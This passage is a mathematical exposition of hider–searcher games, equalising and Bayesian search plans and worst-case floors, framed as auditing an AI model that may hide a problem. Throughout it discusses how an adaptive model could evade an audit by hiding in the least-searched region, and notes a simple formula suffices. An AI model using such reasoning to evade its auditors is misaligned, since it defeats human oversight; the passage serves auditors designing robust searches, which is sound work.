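Suppose three tests take 1, 2 and 5 days, and each detects its target half the time. Then $T = 8$, and the value is 16 − 17/8, or 13.9 days. The searcher picks the first test with probability proportional to its length, then cycles through the tests in a fixed order, so the five-day test comes first five times in eight. If the searcher always ran the tests from quickest to slowest and kept repeating that order, a hider who expected this would hide in the five-day test's region and go undetected for 16 days on average.

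### When equalising fails

The equalising strategy is not always optimal. Lidbetter gives a simple counterexample with two regions, where each look takes one unit of time and the detection probabilities are 1/2 in region 1 and 15/16 in region 2. Four failed looks in region 1 are exactly as informative as one failed look in region 2, because both multiply the odds that the hider is there by 1/16.

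The equalising probabilities are 15/23 for region 1 and 8/23 for region 2. In reply, the searcher can start in either region, but must then look in region 2 once for every four looks in region 1. The table gives the expected time to detection for three such sequences, which differ only in when the searcher looks in region 2.

| Looks that go to region 2 (all others go to region 1) | Hider in region 1 | Hider in region 2 |
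|---|---|---|
| 1st, 6th, 11th, … | 3.067 | 1.333 |
| 2nd, 7th, 12th, … | 2.533 | 2.333 |
| 3rd, 8th, 13th, … | 2.267 | 3.333 |
| Second row with probability 16/19, third row with probability 3/19 | 2.491 | 2.491 |

The sequences in the first two rows are both best replies to the equalising strategy, and hold the hider to an average of 170/69, or about 2.464. But a hider lasts longer in region 1 than in region 2 against either sequence, and therefore against any mixture of the two. The hider can therefore do better by using region 1 more often.

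The hider's optimal probabilities are 15/19 for region 1 and 4/19 for region 2, so the searcher should start in region 1. If that look fails, the probability of region 1 falls to 15/23, the same as its initial probability under the equalising strategy. The searcher is then indifferent between making the second look in region 2 (the second row of the table) and waiting until the third look to search there (the third row). Mixing these options with probabilities 16/19 and 3/19 makes the expected time the same in both regions. The value of the game is 142/57, or about 2.491.

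So the hider raises the probability of region 1 from 0.65 to 0.79, a considerable change, and gains about 1 percent in expected time.

In other pairs of regions the equalising strategy works exactly. Roberts and Gittins found the best-known family in 1978. For two regions with equal look times, the equalising strategy is optimal whenever

$$(1-q_1)^k = (1-q_2)^{k+1}$$

for some whole number $k$ from 1 to 12. (Lidbetter's review has a misprint here, with $q_1$ on both sides. Bui and colleagues state the condition correctly.) Detection probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5 satisfy it with $k = 1$. The hider uses the two regions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the searcher looks in region 1 every third time, starting with the first look one time in five and with the second look otherwise. Both regions then give an expected time of 2.8.

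### What holds in every game

Nobody has a general formula for the value when detection probabilities differ, and Lidbetter considers one an unrealistic goal. But Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook (2021), in *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations*, proved that both players have optimal strategies for any detection probabilities below 1 and any look times. Bram had shown this only for equal look times. The proof takes some work because the searcher can choose among infinitely many sequences, so von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply.

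They also proved that an optimal hider uses every region with positive probability. If the hider never used some region, a searcher playing a best reply would never look there, and the hider could hide there undetected forever. Unlike in the allocation game with unequal stakes, the searcher can't safely ignore any region, however good the test for it. Adding a region therefore always raises the value, even if the new region is a poor hiding place.

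An optimal searcher makes the expected time to find the hider the same in every region, and needs to mix at most $n$ search sequences to do so, though sometimes one is enough. Each sequence gives a list of $n$ expected times, one per region, and choosing randomly among sequences averages their lists. All the searcher's best replies to the hider's optimal probabilities have the same expected time when the regions are weighted by those probabilities, so their lists lie on a flat surface with $n-1$ dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points on such a surface is also a weighted average of at most $n$ of them.

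Each of the $n$ sequences follows the index rule against the hider's optimal probabilities and breaks ties for the next look by a fixed order of preference among the regions. In Lidbetter's case, the searcher's only random choice is between a sequence that always prefers region 1 in a tie and one that always prefers region 2. The hider could usually exploit a searcher who always broke ties the same way.

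This also gives a way to check whether a guessed set of hiding probabilities is optimal. There are at most $n!$ orders of preference, so it is enough to solve a finite game in which the searcher chooses among at most $n!$ sequences. That means up to 120 sequences for five regions, which is easy, and up to 40,320 for eight.

### How much the simple strategy loses

If a guess fails the test, Clarkson and Lin's method computes the answer to any desired accuracy. It first solves a small game in which the searcher has only $n$ sequences. The solution includes hiding probabilities, and the index rule gives the searcher's best reply to them. The method adds this reply to the searcher's list, solves the slightly larger game, and repeats. The value of each small game is an upper limit on the true value, because the searcher has fewer options than in the full game. The expected time of the best reply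 is a lower limit. With eight regions, the two limits came within one part in a million after an average of 113 rounds.

Clarkson and Lin used the method to test how good the equalising strategy is in general. They generated 1,000 games per region, so 2,000 games with two regions and 8,000 with eight. They drew the look times at random between 1 and 5. They drew the detection probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 in the widest of four sampling schemes, and from ranges such as 0.5 to 0.9 in the narrower ones. They measured the loss in expected time in every game, and tested whether the equalising strategy was exactly optimal in games with up to five regions.

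| Regions | Equalising optimal, detection 0.1–0.9 | Mean loss, same games | 95 percent of these games lose at most | Equalising optimal, detection 0.5–0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 0.32% | 1.43% | 87% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.54% | 1.72% | 92% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.74% | 1.77% | 98% |
| 8 | not tested | 0.88% | 1.78% | not tested |

In the widest scheme, equalising is rarely optimal once there are several regions, but it is nearly always close. A hider that can roughly estimate how long it would last in each region doesn't need to solve the game. The difficulty of computing an optimal hiding strategy therefore gives an auditor little reassurance, since a one-line formula gets within 2 percent of the optimum in most of these games. These figures assume that the hider knows the detection probabilities and look times, which may be much harder to obtain than the formula.

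The equalising strategy falls short because it doesn't account for what the searcher learns from a failed look. Suppose a quick test takes one hour and finds a hider in its region with probability 0.2, while a slow test takes four hours and finds a hider in its region with probability 0.8. Both offer 0.2 per hour at the first look, so the equalising strategy hides in each region with equal probability. But a hider in the quick test's region has a 41 percent chance of escaping four hours of testing, compared with 20 percent in the slow test's region. Four failed hours with the slow test are therefore stronger evidence that the hider is elsewhere. Against a hider who uses the regions equally, the searcher's best replies take at most 7.8 hours on average to find a hider in the slow test's region, and at least 9.0 hours to find one in the quick test's region. The hider should therefore favour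 the quick test's region.

Clarkson and Lin measure this effect by $-\ln(1-q_i)/t_i$, which they call the future benefit of a look. It is 0.22 for the quick test and 0.40 for the slow one. It equals the detection rate $a_i$ that the region would have in the allocation game if effort were finely divisible. For very short looks, $q_i/t_i$ and $-\ln(1-q_i)/t_i$ are nearly equal, and the conflict disappears. They are far apart in Lidbetter's case, where a look in region 2 is 1.9 times as likely as a look in region 1 to find a hider who is there, but has four times the future benefit.

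A further experiment by Clarkson and Lin supports this explanation. They generated 5,000 games with two regions, and the equalising strategy was not optimal in 3,049 of them. In 3,001 of those, the hider's optimal strategy gave more weight to the region where the searcher learned less from a failed look. If the hider could relocate after every failed look, as in a game that Norris solved, the searcher would learn nothing useful from old failures, and equalising before every look would be optimal.

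The size of the loss also fits this explanation. When detection probabilities are high, the search usually ends within a few looks, before the searcher can make much use of the information from failed ones. With five regions and probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9, equalising was optimal in 98 percent of games. The information matters more in long searches and when the tests differ greatly between regions. Clarkson and colleagues also tried games like Lidbetter's, in which the right number of failed looks in each region restores the original probabilities. With five regions, equalising was optimal in 26 percent of these games, compared with 7 percent of the others, presumably because the searcher becomes indifferent again at regular intervals.

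The example with detection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 is unfavourable for equalising. The hider should use region 2 with probability 0.84, but the equalising strategy uses it with probability 0.75. This gives an expected search time of 3.79, about 2 percent below the game's value of 3.87.

### When the search may stop at any time

Expected search time is a sensible payoff for a searcher who can always keep looking. But an audit usually ends on a release date or when the money runs out, and the auditor may not know in advance when that will be. A searcher with a known deadline would want the highest guaranteed probability of finding the hider before it. The best plan for two looks might differ from the best plan for twenty, in which case a searcher who didn't know the deadline would have to compromise.

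Lin and Singham (2016), in *Finding a hider by an unknown deadline*, proved that a single randomised search strategy gives the highest guaranteed probability of detection for every deadline. This holds even when the hider knows the deadline and the searcher does not.

In the two-region example, a single plan gives the best guarantee whether the searcher has one look or two. With one look, the searcher should choose region 1 with probability 0.25, which guarantees at least a 0.225 probability of finding the hider. With two looks, the best guarantee is 0.414, achieved by looking once in each region with probability 0.46 and twice in region 2 otherwise. To meet both requirements, the searcher looks first in region 1 with probability 0.25 and, if that look fails, looks next in region 2. If the first look is in region 2 and fails, the second is in region 1 with probability 0.28 and in region 2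 otherwise. The plan then includes a look in region 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.46, as required. Adding a third look in the same way raises the guarantee to 0.565.

A searcher who instead repeated the one-look strategy with independent draws would find the hider with probability only 0.399 within two looks and 0.535 within three, because they would sometimes waste a second look on region 1. The hider's best probabilities depend on the deadline. It should hide in region 1 with probability 0.25 if there will be one look and 0.19 if there will be two. But even a hider who knows the deadline cannot reduce the searcher's chance of success below these guarantees.

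The plan that minimises expected time can do very badly at a short deadline. In this example, it always begins with two looks in region 2, so a search that ends after those looks cannot find a hider in region 1. The plan for unknown deadlines would have found that hider with probability 0.414, though it takes slightly longer on average, about 3.96 looks compared with 3.87. An earlier technical report, *Robust search policies against an intelligent evader* (Lin and Singham, 2015), compared the two kinds of plan and judged the one for unknown deadlines more robust when a look takes the same time in every region. An auditor who might lose access to the model halfway through would probably accept an average delay of 2 percent to avoid leaving a region unchecked at the start.

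## What a Bayesian plan loses when the hider adapts

An auditor usually has some idea where a problem is most likely to be, perhaps because earlier models went wrong mainly in one kind of task. A Bayesian plan expresses these beliefs as a prior and allocates the search budget in the way that would be best if the prior were correct. Search teams use such plans to look for missing ships and aircraft. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, calls the approach the "gold standard" and notes that it underlies the US Coast Guard's planning software. But if the hider chooses a region based on what it knows of the plan, a Bayesian plan can do far worse than one that ignores the prior.

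### Koopman's solution

Koopman first described the best allocation for a known prior in *Search and Screening*, which was confidential. Koopman (1957) published much the same results in a journal, using different methods.

Suppose the searcher divides effort $X$ among $n$ regions and believes that the hider is in region $i$ with probability $p_i$. With exponential detection, the chance of success is $\sum_i p_i(1 - e^{-a_i x_i})$. A little more effort $dx$ in region $i$ raises it by $p_i a_i e^{-a_i x_i}\,dx$. If this return were higher in one searched region than in another, the searcher could gain by moving some effort from the second to the first. The best plan therefore brings the return down to the same level $c$ in every region it covers, and leaves out any region where even the first bit of effort would return less than $c$. This gives

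$$x_i = \frac{1}{a_i}\ln\frac{p_i a_i}{c} \;\text{ if } p_i a_i > c, \qquad x_i = 0 \;\text{ otherwise},$$

where $c$ is the number that makes the efforts add up to $X$.

Take four regions with a detection rate of 1, a budget of 4, and a prior of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03. Then $c$ is 0.056. This is more than 0.03, so the searcher spends nothing in region 4. (Without the second half of the formula, region 4 would get an effort of −0.47.)

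| Region | Prior | Effort | Chance of detection if the hider is there | The same with 1 unit in each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.52 | 0.919 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.27 | 0.718 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.194 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.632 |

Weighted by the prior, the Bayesian plan finds the hider with probability 0.801.

The searcher could also arrive at this plan step by step. They spend the first 1.25 units on region 1, until its probability drops to that of region 2. They then search both until they have spent 3.35 units in total, when region 3 becomes equally attractive. They do not start on region 4 until they have spent 5.89 units. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, points out that Koopman had already compared the two approaches. A searcher who updates the probabilities after each failure and then plans the next stage spends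 the same total in each region as one who plans the whole budget at the start.

So updating doesn't solve the searcher's problem here. After the searcher has used all 4 units of the budget without success, the probability that the hider is in region 4, given that there is a hider, has risen from 3 to 15 percent. The other three regions are at 28 percent each.

### Where the hider goes

The plan has a 0.801 chance of success if the prior is right. Its worst-case chance is zero, because an adaptive hider goes to region 4. Equal effort gives 0.632 in both cases, and is the minimax plan here because the detection rates are equal. Compared with equal effort, using the prior raises the chance of success by 0.169 if the prior is right and lowers it by 0.632 if the hider adapts. To adapt, the hider only needs to know which region the searcher considers least likely, not the formula or the exact probabilities.

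Even a mildly lopsided prior can produce such gaps. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, observed that diminishing returns lead to a "highly discriminatory search plan" unless effort is unlimited. Morse's example has four sites with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and one unit of effort. The best plan puts about 0.6 units into the first site, 0.4 into the second and none into the other two, although there is a 0.3 probability that the target is in one of those two.

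Hong shows that with two regions and a detection rate of 1 in both, the less likely region gets no search effort until the budget passes $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the hider is in the more likely region. For $p = 0.9$, that threshold is 2.2 units. If the hider is in the more likely region, the searcher will have found it by then with probability 0.889.

Even a prior that gives every region equal probability can leave one unsearched, because the cut-off applies to $p_i a_i$, the prior probability times the detection rate. In the naval models that Engler reviews, a region's detection rate falls as its area grows. Suppose two regions are equally likely, but one is ten times larger, so the small region has a rate of 1 and the large one a rate of 0.1. The searcher then puts the first 2.3 units of search effort into the small region. An auditor with one quick test and one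 slow test would do the same, and a hider could be safe in the slow test's region even if the auditor never thought it an unlikely place.

On a continuous map, the plan leaves the area outside a circle unsearched. Hong considers a target whose position follows a bell curve around a central point, as a lost ship's might around its last reported position. The best plan searches a disc around that point, most heavily in the middle, and expands the disc as the search goes on. When the searcher's calculated chance of success reaches 0.908, the disc has a radius of 2.8 standard deviations. A lost ship is outside it less than 2 percent of the time, but a ship trying to escape would only have to travel a little beyond its edge.

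Morse describes the same problem for a border patrol. Suppose infiltrators use only some stretches of a border. A patrol that notices this can stop more of them by abandoning the other stretches. If the infiltrators find out, they can cross the abandoned stretches without losses. The patrol's information about past crossings was accurate, but acting on it changed where the next crossings took place.

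For a long time this mattered little in practice. Hohzaki explains that submarines used to be slow compared with the forces hunting them, so success depended mostly on the search plan, and researchers turned to games as submarines became more mobile. Dambreville and Le Cadre (2001), in *Distribution of continuous search effort for the detection of a target*, write that a method based on a probabilistic prior "forbids any reactive behavior of the target".

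### A wrong prior and an adaptive hider

Priors are often wrong even when nobody is trying to exploit them. To compare the loss from such errors with the loss from an adapting hider, suppose the searcher believes the probabilities are $b_i$ when they are really $p_i$. Let all detection rates be 1 and the budget be large enough for every region to get some effort.

By Koopman's formula, a hider in region $i$ escapes with probability $e^{-x_i} = c/b_i$. Multiplying these equations together for all $n$ regions gives $e^{-X} = c^n/(b_1 b_2 \cdots b_n)$, so $c = B e^{-X/n}$, where $B$ is the geometric mean of the believed probabilities. The true chance of missing the hider is therefore $B e^{-X/n}\sum_i p_i/b_i$. If the searcher had known the true probabilities, with geometric mean $P$, it would have been $nP e^{-X/n}$. The wrong prior thus costs

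$$e^{-X/n}\left(B\sum_i \frac{p_i}{b_i} - nP\right)$$

in detection probability. Chen and colleagues give the same expression. (Their formula for the search times themselves is wrong, because it multiplies the logarithms by a constant where it should add one.)

Dividing one miss probability by the other gives the arithmetic mean of the ratios $p_i/b_i$ divided by their geometric mean. This quotient is 1 if the prior is right and greater than 1 otherwise, but it stays close to 1 as long as the ratios don't differ too much.

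In the four-region example, a budget of 8 is enough to search every region, and the Bayesian plan allocates 3.68, 2.42, 1.37 and 0.53 units to them. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The searcher has then overrated region 1 and underrated the others, giving region 3 less than half its true probability. The plan still finds the hider with probability 0.893, compared with 0.901 for a searcher who knew the true probabilities.

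An adaptive hider goes to the region with the smallest believed probability, where $1/b_i$ is largest. It escapes with probability $e^{-X/n}B/b_{\min}$, compared with $e^{-X/n}$ under equal effort. In the example, $B/b_{\min}$ is 0.131/0.03, or about 4.4, so the hider is more than four times as likely to escape as it would be if the searcher ignored the prior and spread effort equally. The Bayesian plan finds the hider with probability 0.409, compared with 0.865 for equal effort.

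| Hider, with a budget of 8 | Bayesian plan | Best available plan | Extra effort needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the searcher's prior | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0 |
| Follows somewhat different probabilities | 0.893 | 0.901 | 0.3 |
| Adapts to the plan | 0.409 | 0.865 | 5.9 |

The 5.9 units in the last row are the 5.89 units that the searcher has to spend before starting on region 4. After that, the searcher divides any extra effort equally among all four regions. Against an adaptive hider, a Bayesian plan with budget $X$ is therefore exactly as good as equal effort with a budget of $X - 5.89$. A larger budget makes this loss less important but doesn't reduce it.

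The last row also uses a different standard of comparison. A searcher who knew that the hider was in region 4 could have put all 8 units there and almost certainly succeeded. No plan can achieve this against a hider who anticipates it, so the fair comparison is with the value of the game. Better data about past hiders would reduce the loss in the second row but might not reduce the loss in the third. If the hider learns of the searcher's more accurate prior, the hider moves to whichever region is least likely under that prior.

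With a mild prior, the Bayesian plan can also lose much more than it gains. With Morse's probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a budget of 4, every region gets some effort. If the prior is right, the plan finds the hider with probability 0.674, only 0.042 better than equal effort. If the hider adapts and chooses the fourth region, the probability falls to 0.186, which is 0.446 worse than equal effort.

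Hong criticizes Bayesian plans more generally. The detection probability that a searcher computes is subjective, because it averages over the prior. The true probability depends only on where the target is and how much effort went there. In the four-region example with a budget of 4, the subjective probability is 0.801, but the true one is 0.919, 0.718, 0.194 or 0, depending on which region holds the target. Hong proves that, under mild conditions, some other prior would have led to a plan with a higher true detection probability at every moment of the search, and concludes that the gold standard isn't truly optimal.

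This criticism seems too hard on the Bayesian. A better prior would give more weight to the target's actual location, but nobody can choose that prior without knowing the location. Any plan that spreads a limited budget has the same defect, including equal effort. But the distinction between the two probabilities is useful for an auditor, who can easily think 0.801 depends only on the tests when it depends partly on the auditor's beliefs. Hong also mentions a search with no adversary in which the true probability was zero. Because of misinformation, the first model in the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 left out the aircraft's true location, so searchers could never find it in the area the model covered.

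### Delay when there is no deadline

In the sequential game, the searcher never gives up, so a Bayesian plan eventually reaches every region with a positive prior. The loss from using the prior is therefore extra search time.

Suppose there are two regions, each look takes one unit of time and succeeds half the time if the hider is there, and the prior is 0.9 for region 1 and 0.1 for region 2. Each failed look in region 1 halves the value of the next look there. The searcher following the index rule therefore looks in region 1 four times, then in region 2, and alternates from then on. A hider in region 1 lasts 2.125 looks on average. The searcher first checks region 2 on the fifth look and then on every second look, so a hider there lasts 5 + 2 = 7 looks on average. If the prior is right, the overall average is 0.9 × 2.125 + 0.1 × 7, or 2.61 looks. Minimax play takes 3.5 looks on average,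 whichever region the hider chooses.

The Bayesian searcher saves 0.89 looks if the prior is right and loses 3.5 if the hider takes the unlikely region. As the prior puts more probability on region 1, the possible loss grows without limit, but the possible saving approaches a limit because even a searcher who knows that the hider is in region 1 needs two looks on average. If region 2 has probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, the searcher looks in region 1 $\log_2((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$ times, rounded up to a whole number, before first looking in region 2. Finding a hider in region 2 takes, on average, three looks more than that number.

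| Prior probability of region 2 | Looks in region 1 before the first in region 2 | Average time if the prior is right | Average time if the hider is in region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2.61 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.10 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 2.01 | 13 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 2.00 | 23 |

The delay grows slowly, by about 3.3 looks each time the prior probability of region 2 falls by a factor of ten. A searcher who gives the region one chance in a million still searches it on the 21st look. The best search leaves the region out entirely only if its prior is exactly zero.

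Weak tests make the delay much longer because each failed look is weaker evidence that the hider is elsewhere. If a look in the correct region succeeds only one time in ten and region 2 has a prior of 0.01, the searcher makes 44 looks in region 1 before trying region 2, so an audit that ended after 40 looks would never test region 2. A hider in region 2 lasts 63 looks on average, compared with 19.5 under minimax play.

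### How much a clean result means

Most audits probably end without finding anything, and the auditor then has to say how reassuring that is. Let $h$ be the probability, before the audit, that a hider exists, and $d$ the probability that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that there is no hider after a clean result:

$$\frac{1-h}{(1-h) + h(1-d)}.$$

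Suppose $h$ is 0.1, so the auditor starts 90 percent confident that the model is hiding nothing. The auditor searches the four regions again, with a budget of 4.

| Search and hider | $d$ | Confidence in absence after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian plan, prior right | 0.801 | 97.8% |
| Bayesian plan, adaptive hider | 0 | 90.0% |
| Equal effort, either hider | 0.632 | 96.1% |

After a clean audit, an auditor who trusts the prior will report a 97.8 percent probability that there is no hider. If any hider would have adapted, the audit was certain to come out clean whether or not there was one, so it provided no evidence and the right figure is still 90 percent. The auditor can't tell from the result which case applies. Searching all regions with equal effort supports a slightly lower figure, 96.1 percent, but that figure doesn't depend on how the hider chose its region.

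More searching can widen the gap between apparent and real confidence. If the auditor raises the budget from 4 to 5.89, all the extra effort goes to the first three regions. Confidence in absence, computed from the prior, rises to 98.7 percent, but a hider in region 4 still has no chance of being found.

An auditor may also be unsure whether a hider would adapt. If the chance is one half, the Bayesian plan finds a hider with probability 0.40, and a clean result supports 93.8 percent confidence that there is no hider. Equal effort finds more hiders on average when the chance of adaptation exceeds about 21 percent. Below that, the Bayesian plan finds more, but it still does worse than equal effort against hiders that adapt, which may be the ones the auditor most wants to find.

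### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian could fairly object that these examples show only what happens with a bad prior. A prior is supposed to include everything the searcher knows. A searcher who expects the hider to read the plan but still gives region 4 a probability of 0.03 doesn't believe their own numbers. If the prior correctly describes how the hider reasons and where it will hide as a result, the Bayesian plan is by definition the best plan.

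The minimax plan is a Bayesian plan for one prior. Suppose the searcher believes that the hider chooses each region with probability proportional to $1/a_i$, as an optimal hider does. Then $p_i a_i$ is the same in every region, so the logarithms in Koopman's formula are all equal and the formula gives efforts proportional to $1/a_i$, which is the minimax allocation. Nakai shows that this allocation is the searcher's only best reply to those hiding probabilities. In the four-region example, a Bayesian who gives each region a probability of 1/4 spends 1 unit in each and gets the full guarantee of 0.632.

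So a searcher can still use Bayesian reasoning against an adaptive hider, at least in the allocation game. Where the searcher has to randomise, the right prior is not quite enough. In the sequential example with two regions, the optimal hider uses each with probability 1/2. Lidbetter points out that the searcher then has many equally good replies, since any sequence will do if the first two looks cover both regions, the next two do so again, and so on. One such reply is to always start with region 1 and alternate. It takes 3.5 looks on average against that hider, the same as minimax play, but the average rises to 4 if the hider finds out about the fixed order and moves to region 2. The loss is greater in the one-look game, where always looking in the same region is also a best reply to the optimal hiding probabilities but never finds a hider who expects it. A Bayesian has no reason to prefer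 a random choice between equally good options, and needs one here only because the hider might predict the choice.

It is also difficult to write down a prior that models the hider's reasoning. A searcher who expects an adaptive hider to choose region 4 might put all 4 units there. This finds a hider in region 4 with probability 0.982, but a hider who anticipates the plan can choose any other region and be safe. A more cautious searcher might give equal weight to the original prior and to a hider in region 4. The combined prior is 0.35, 0.10, 0.035 and 0.515, and Koopman's formula now allocates 1.62, 0.37, 0 and 2.01 units. Region 3 is now unsearched, so a hider there is safe.

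## Using a prior while limiting the worst case

A searcher who worries about unsearched regions can put a direct requirement on the plan instead of inventing a prior that protects those regions. The plan must find the hider with at least some stated probability wherever it is and, subject to that, do as well as possible if the prior is right. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed this kind of compromise for statistics in general. They considered only procedures whose worst-case risk exceeds the minimax risk by no more than a chosen amount, and picked the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from experience. They called the results restricted Bayes solutions.

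In a search, the risk is the chance of missing the hider. A plan's prior-case performance is how well it does if the prior is right, and its worst-case performance is how well it does against the hider's best reply.

### A floor in every region

Suppose effort is divisible, detection is exponential, and the searcher wants to find the hider with probability at least $1 - e^{-m}$, whichever region the hider is in. Region $i$ then needs an effort of at least $m/a_i$, which is its floor. The floors add up to $mS$, where $S = \sum_j 1/a_j$, so $m$ can be at most $X/S$. At that value, the floors use all the available effort $X$, and the plan is the minimax plan.

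After the floors alone, the chance of having missed the hider is $e^{-m}$ in every region, so finding nothing leaves the prior unchanged. The searcher now faces Koopman's problem again, with the same prior and a smaller budget. If $D(B)$ is the detection probability of the Bayesian plan with budget $B$, the prior-case performance of the whole plan is

$$1 - e^{-m}\big[1 - D(X - mS)\big].$$

No other allocation with the same guarantee does better, because each must meet the same floors and Koopman's formula makes the best use of the remaining search effort.

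In the four-region example, with its budget of 4, all the rates are 1, so every region has the same floor.

| Floor | Effort in regions 1 to 4 | Prior-case detection | Worst-case detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52, 1.27, 0.22, 0 | 0.801 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.38, 1.12, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.792 | 0.221 |
| 0.5 | 2.13, 0.87, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.393 |
| 0.75 | 1.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.737 | 0.528 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

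The first quarter-unit of floor lowers the detection probability under the prior by only 0.009 and raises the worst-case probability by 0.221, while the last quarter-unit lowers one and raises the other by about 0.10. The initial loss is small because search has diminishing returns. The Bayesian plan searches regions 1 to 3 until more effort there would add only 0.056 per unit. Effort in region 4 initially adds 0.03 per unit under the prior, so moving effort there loses only 0.026 per unit at first.

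Floors also make a clean result easier to interpret. For the earlier auditor, who starts 90 percent confident that the model is hiding nothing, a clean audit with a floor of 0.5 raises that confidence to 97.5 percent if the prior is right and to 93.7 percent if any hider would have adapted. Under the plain Bayesian plan, the corresponding figures were 97.8 and 90 percent.

The searcher could instead toss a coin to choose between the Bayesian plan and equal effort. That gives 0.716 in the prior case and 0.316 in the worst case, and a floor of 0.5 does better in both. Averaging the two allocations also beats the coin toss, with 0.759 and 0.393. As before, diminishing returns make averaging allocations at least as good as choosing among them at random, in both the prior case and the worst case. The best floor plan is at least as good as the average.

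This argument fails if the first half-unit of effort in each region goes to set-up and finds nothing, because a floor of 0.5 then gives no protection. The searcher could instead put 2.64 units into region 1 and 1.36 into one of the other three, chosen at random. This finds the hider with probability 0.675 in the prior case and 0.192 in the worst case. The best fixed plan with the same worst case reaches only 0.578 in the prior case, because it spends effort on set-up in all four regions. If tests take a lot of set-up, an auditor may do better by checking one of the unlikely regions at random than by putting a little effort into all of them, provided that the hider can't learn which region was chosen.

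### How high to set the floor

The right floor depends on how likely the hider is to adapt. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that it goes wherever detection is least likely, and suppose that it otherwise follows the prior. Raising $m$ slightly helps against both kinds of hider but takes $S$ times as much effort away from the Bayesian part of the plan. The gain and the loss balance when

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = S\,c - M,$$

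where $M$ is the Bayesian plan's chance of a miss with the remaining budget $X - mS$, and $c$ is the return on a further unit of effort in that plan. In the four-region example, the searcher needs no floor if $\alpha$ is below 2.6 percent, and should spread effort equally if it is above 64 percent. The table gives the overall chance of detection for some values in between.

| Chance that the hider adapts | Best floor | Detection with best floor | Bayesian plan | Equal effort |
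|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.737 | 0.721 | 0.632 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.699 | 0.641 | 0.632 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.641 | 0.400 | 0.632 |

A compromise helps most when the chance of adaptation, $\alpha$, is around 20 percent. The two pure plans are then about equally good, and the best floor beats both by almost 0.06. The searcher doesn't need to know $\alpha$ precisely, because a floor of 0.5 comes within about 0.01 of the best result for any $\alpha$ from 5 to 20 percent.

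The same table applies when the searcher knows the prior only within limits. Suppose each region's true probability is at least 90 percent of its prior probability, and the remaining 10 percent of the total could be anywhere. Region 4 could then have any probability from 0.027 to 0.127. The worst case puts the whole remainder on a region where detection is least likely, which is where an adaptive hider would go. So the best plan again has a floor of 0.37, and it finds the hider with probability at least 0.737 for any true probabilities within those limits.

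A searcher who doesn't want to name a probability that the hider adapts could instead minimise regret, the shortfall from what the best plan for each case would have achieved. A floor of about 0.81 gives up 0.079 of detection whether the prior is right or the hider adapts, and any other floor gives up more in one of the two cases. *Robust Sequential Search* (2020) applies a similar idea to someone who examines alternatives one after another without knowing how good they tend to be. In its setup, people with different priors complain if the search rule suits their prior badly, and the searcher wants a rule that keeps every complaint small. In that problem, unlike with floors, the searcher has to randomise.

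### The same compromise in poker

Researchers who write poker programs have studied this trade-off in much larger games. A program can play a near-minimax strategy, which is safe but wins little from weak opponents, or it can build a model of the opponent and play the best reply to it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested how badly such replies fail when the opponent differs from the model. Their reply to a weak program called A60 won 2.17 small bets per hand against it. Against the seven other programs in the comparison, the reply lost every match, by between 0.305 and 0.701 small bets per hand, compared with the 0.75 a player loses by folding every hand.

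Johanson and colleagues' remedy was to solve a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as it can. When it isn't following the model, the opponent also knows what the player believes, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) spells out. In a search, the opponent is the hider who follows the prior with probability $1-\alpha$ and adapts otherwise. Johanson and colleagues proved that each strategy found this way is also the best reply to the model among all strategies that keep the worst-case loss within some limit. So a searcher who assumes a probability of adaptation and solves this game also solves Hodges and Lehmann's problem for some worst-case limit.

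In their experiments, too, the first steps away from the extreme strategy greatly reduced the worst-case loss while giving up little of the winnings against the model. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, give figures for Leduc hold'em, a small poker game. Against one strongly biased opponent, giving the model a weight of one half captured 46 percent of the possible gain while exposing the player to 6 percent of the best reply's worst-case loss. The four-region search happens to give similar numbers. With $\alpha$ at one half, the best floor captures 38 percent of what the prior can add to equal effort, and gives up 7 percent of what the Bayesian plan would lose in the worst case.

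Li and Huang also tested a player who tosses a coin to choose between the best reply to the model and the minimax strategy. This player could lose up to 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for a single strategy computed with the same model and the same weight. The best reply can lose so much that even half of its worst-case loss is large.

Their program also calculates each strategy's worst-case loss before playing it and discards any strategy whose loss exceeds a limit. A bad model of the opponent can then reduce winnings but cannot push the worst-case loss past the limit. The corresponding check for a search plan is simple, since worst-case detection depends only on the smallest $a_i x_i$, which involves the detection rates but not the prior. If region 4's true rate is half what the auditor believes, a floor of 0.5 on $a_4 x_4$ guarantees a detection probability of 0.221 there, not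 0.393. An auditor who relies on floors should therefore probably put more work into measuring detection rates than into refining the prior.

### When the evidence conflicts

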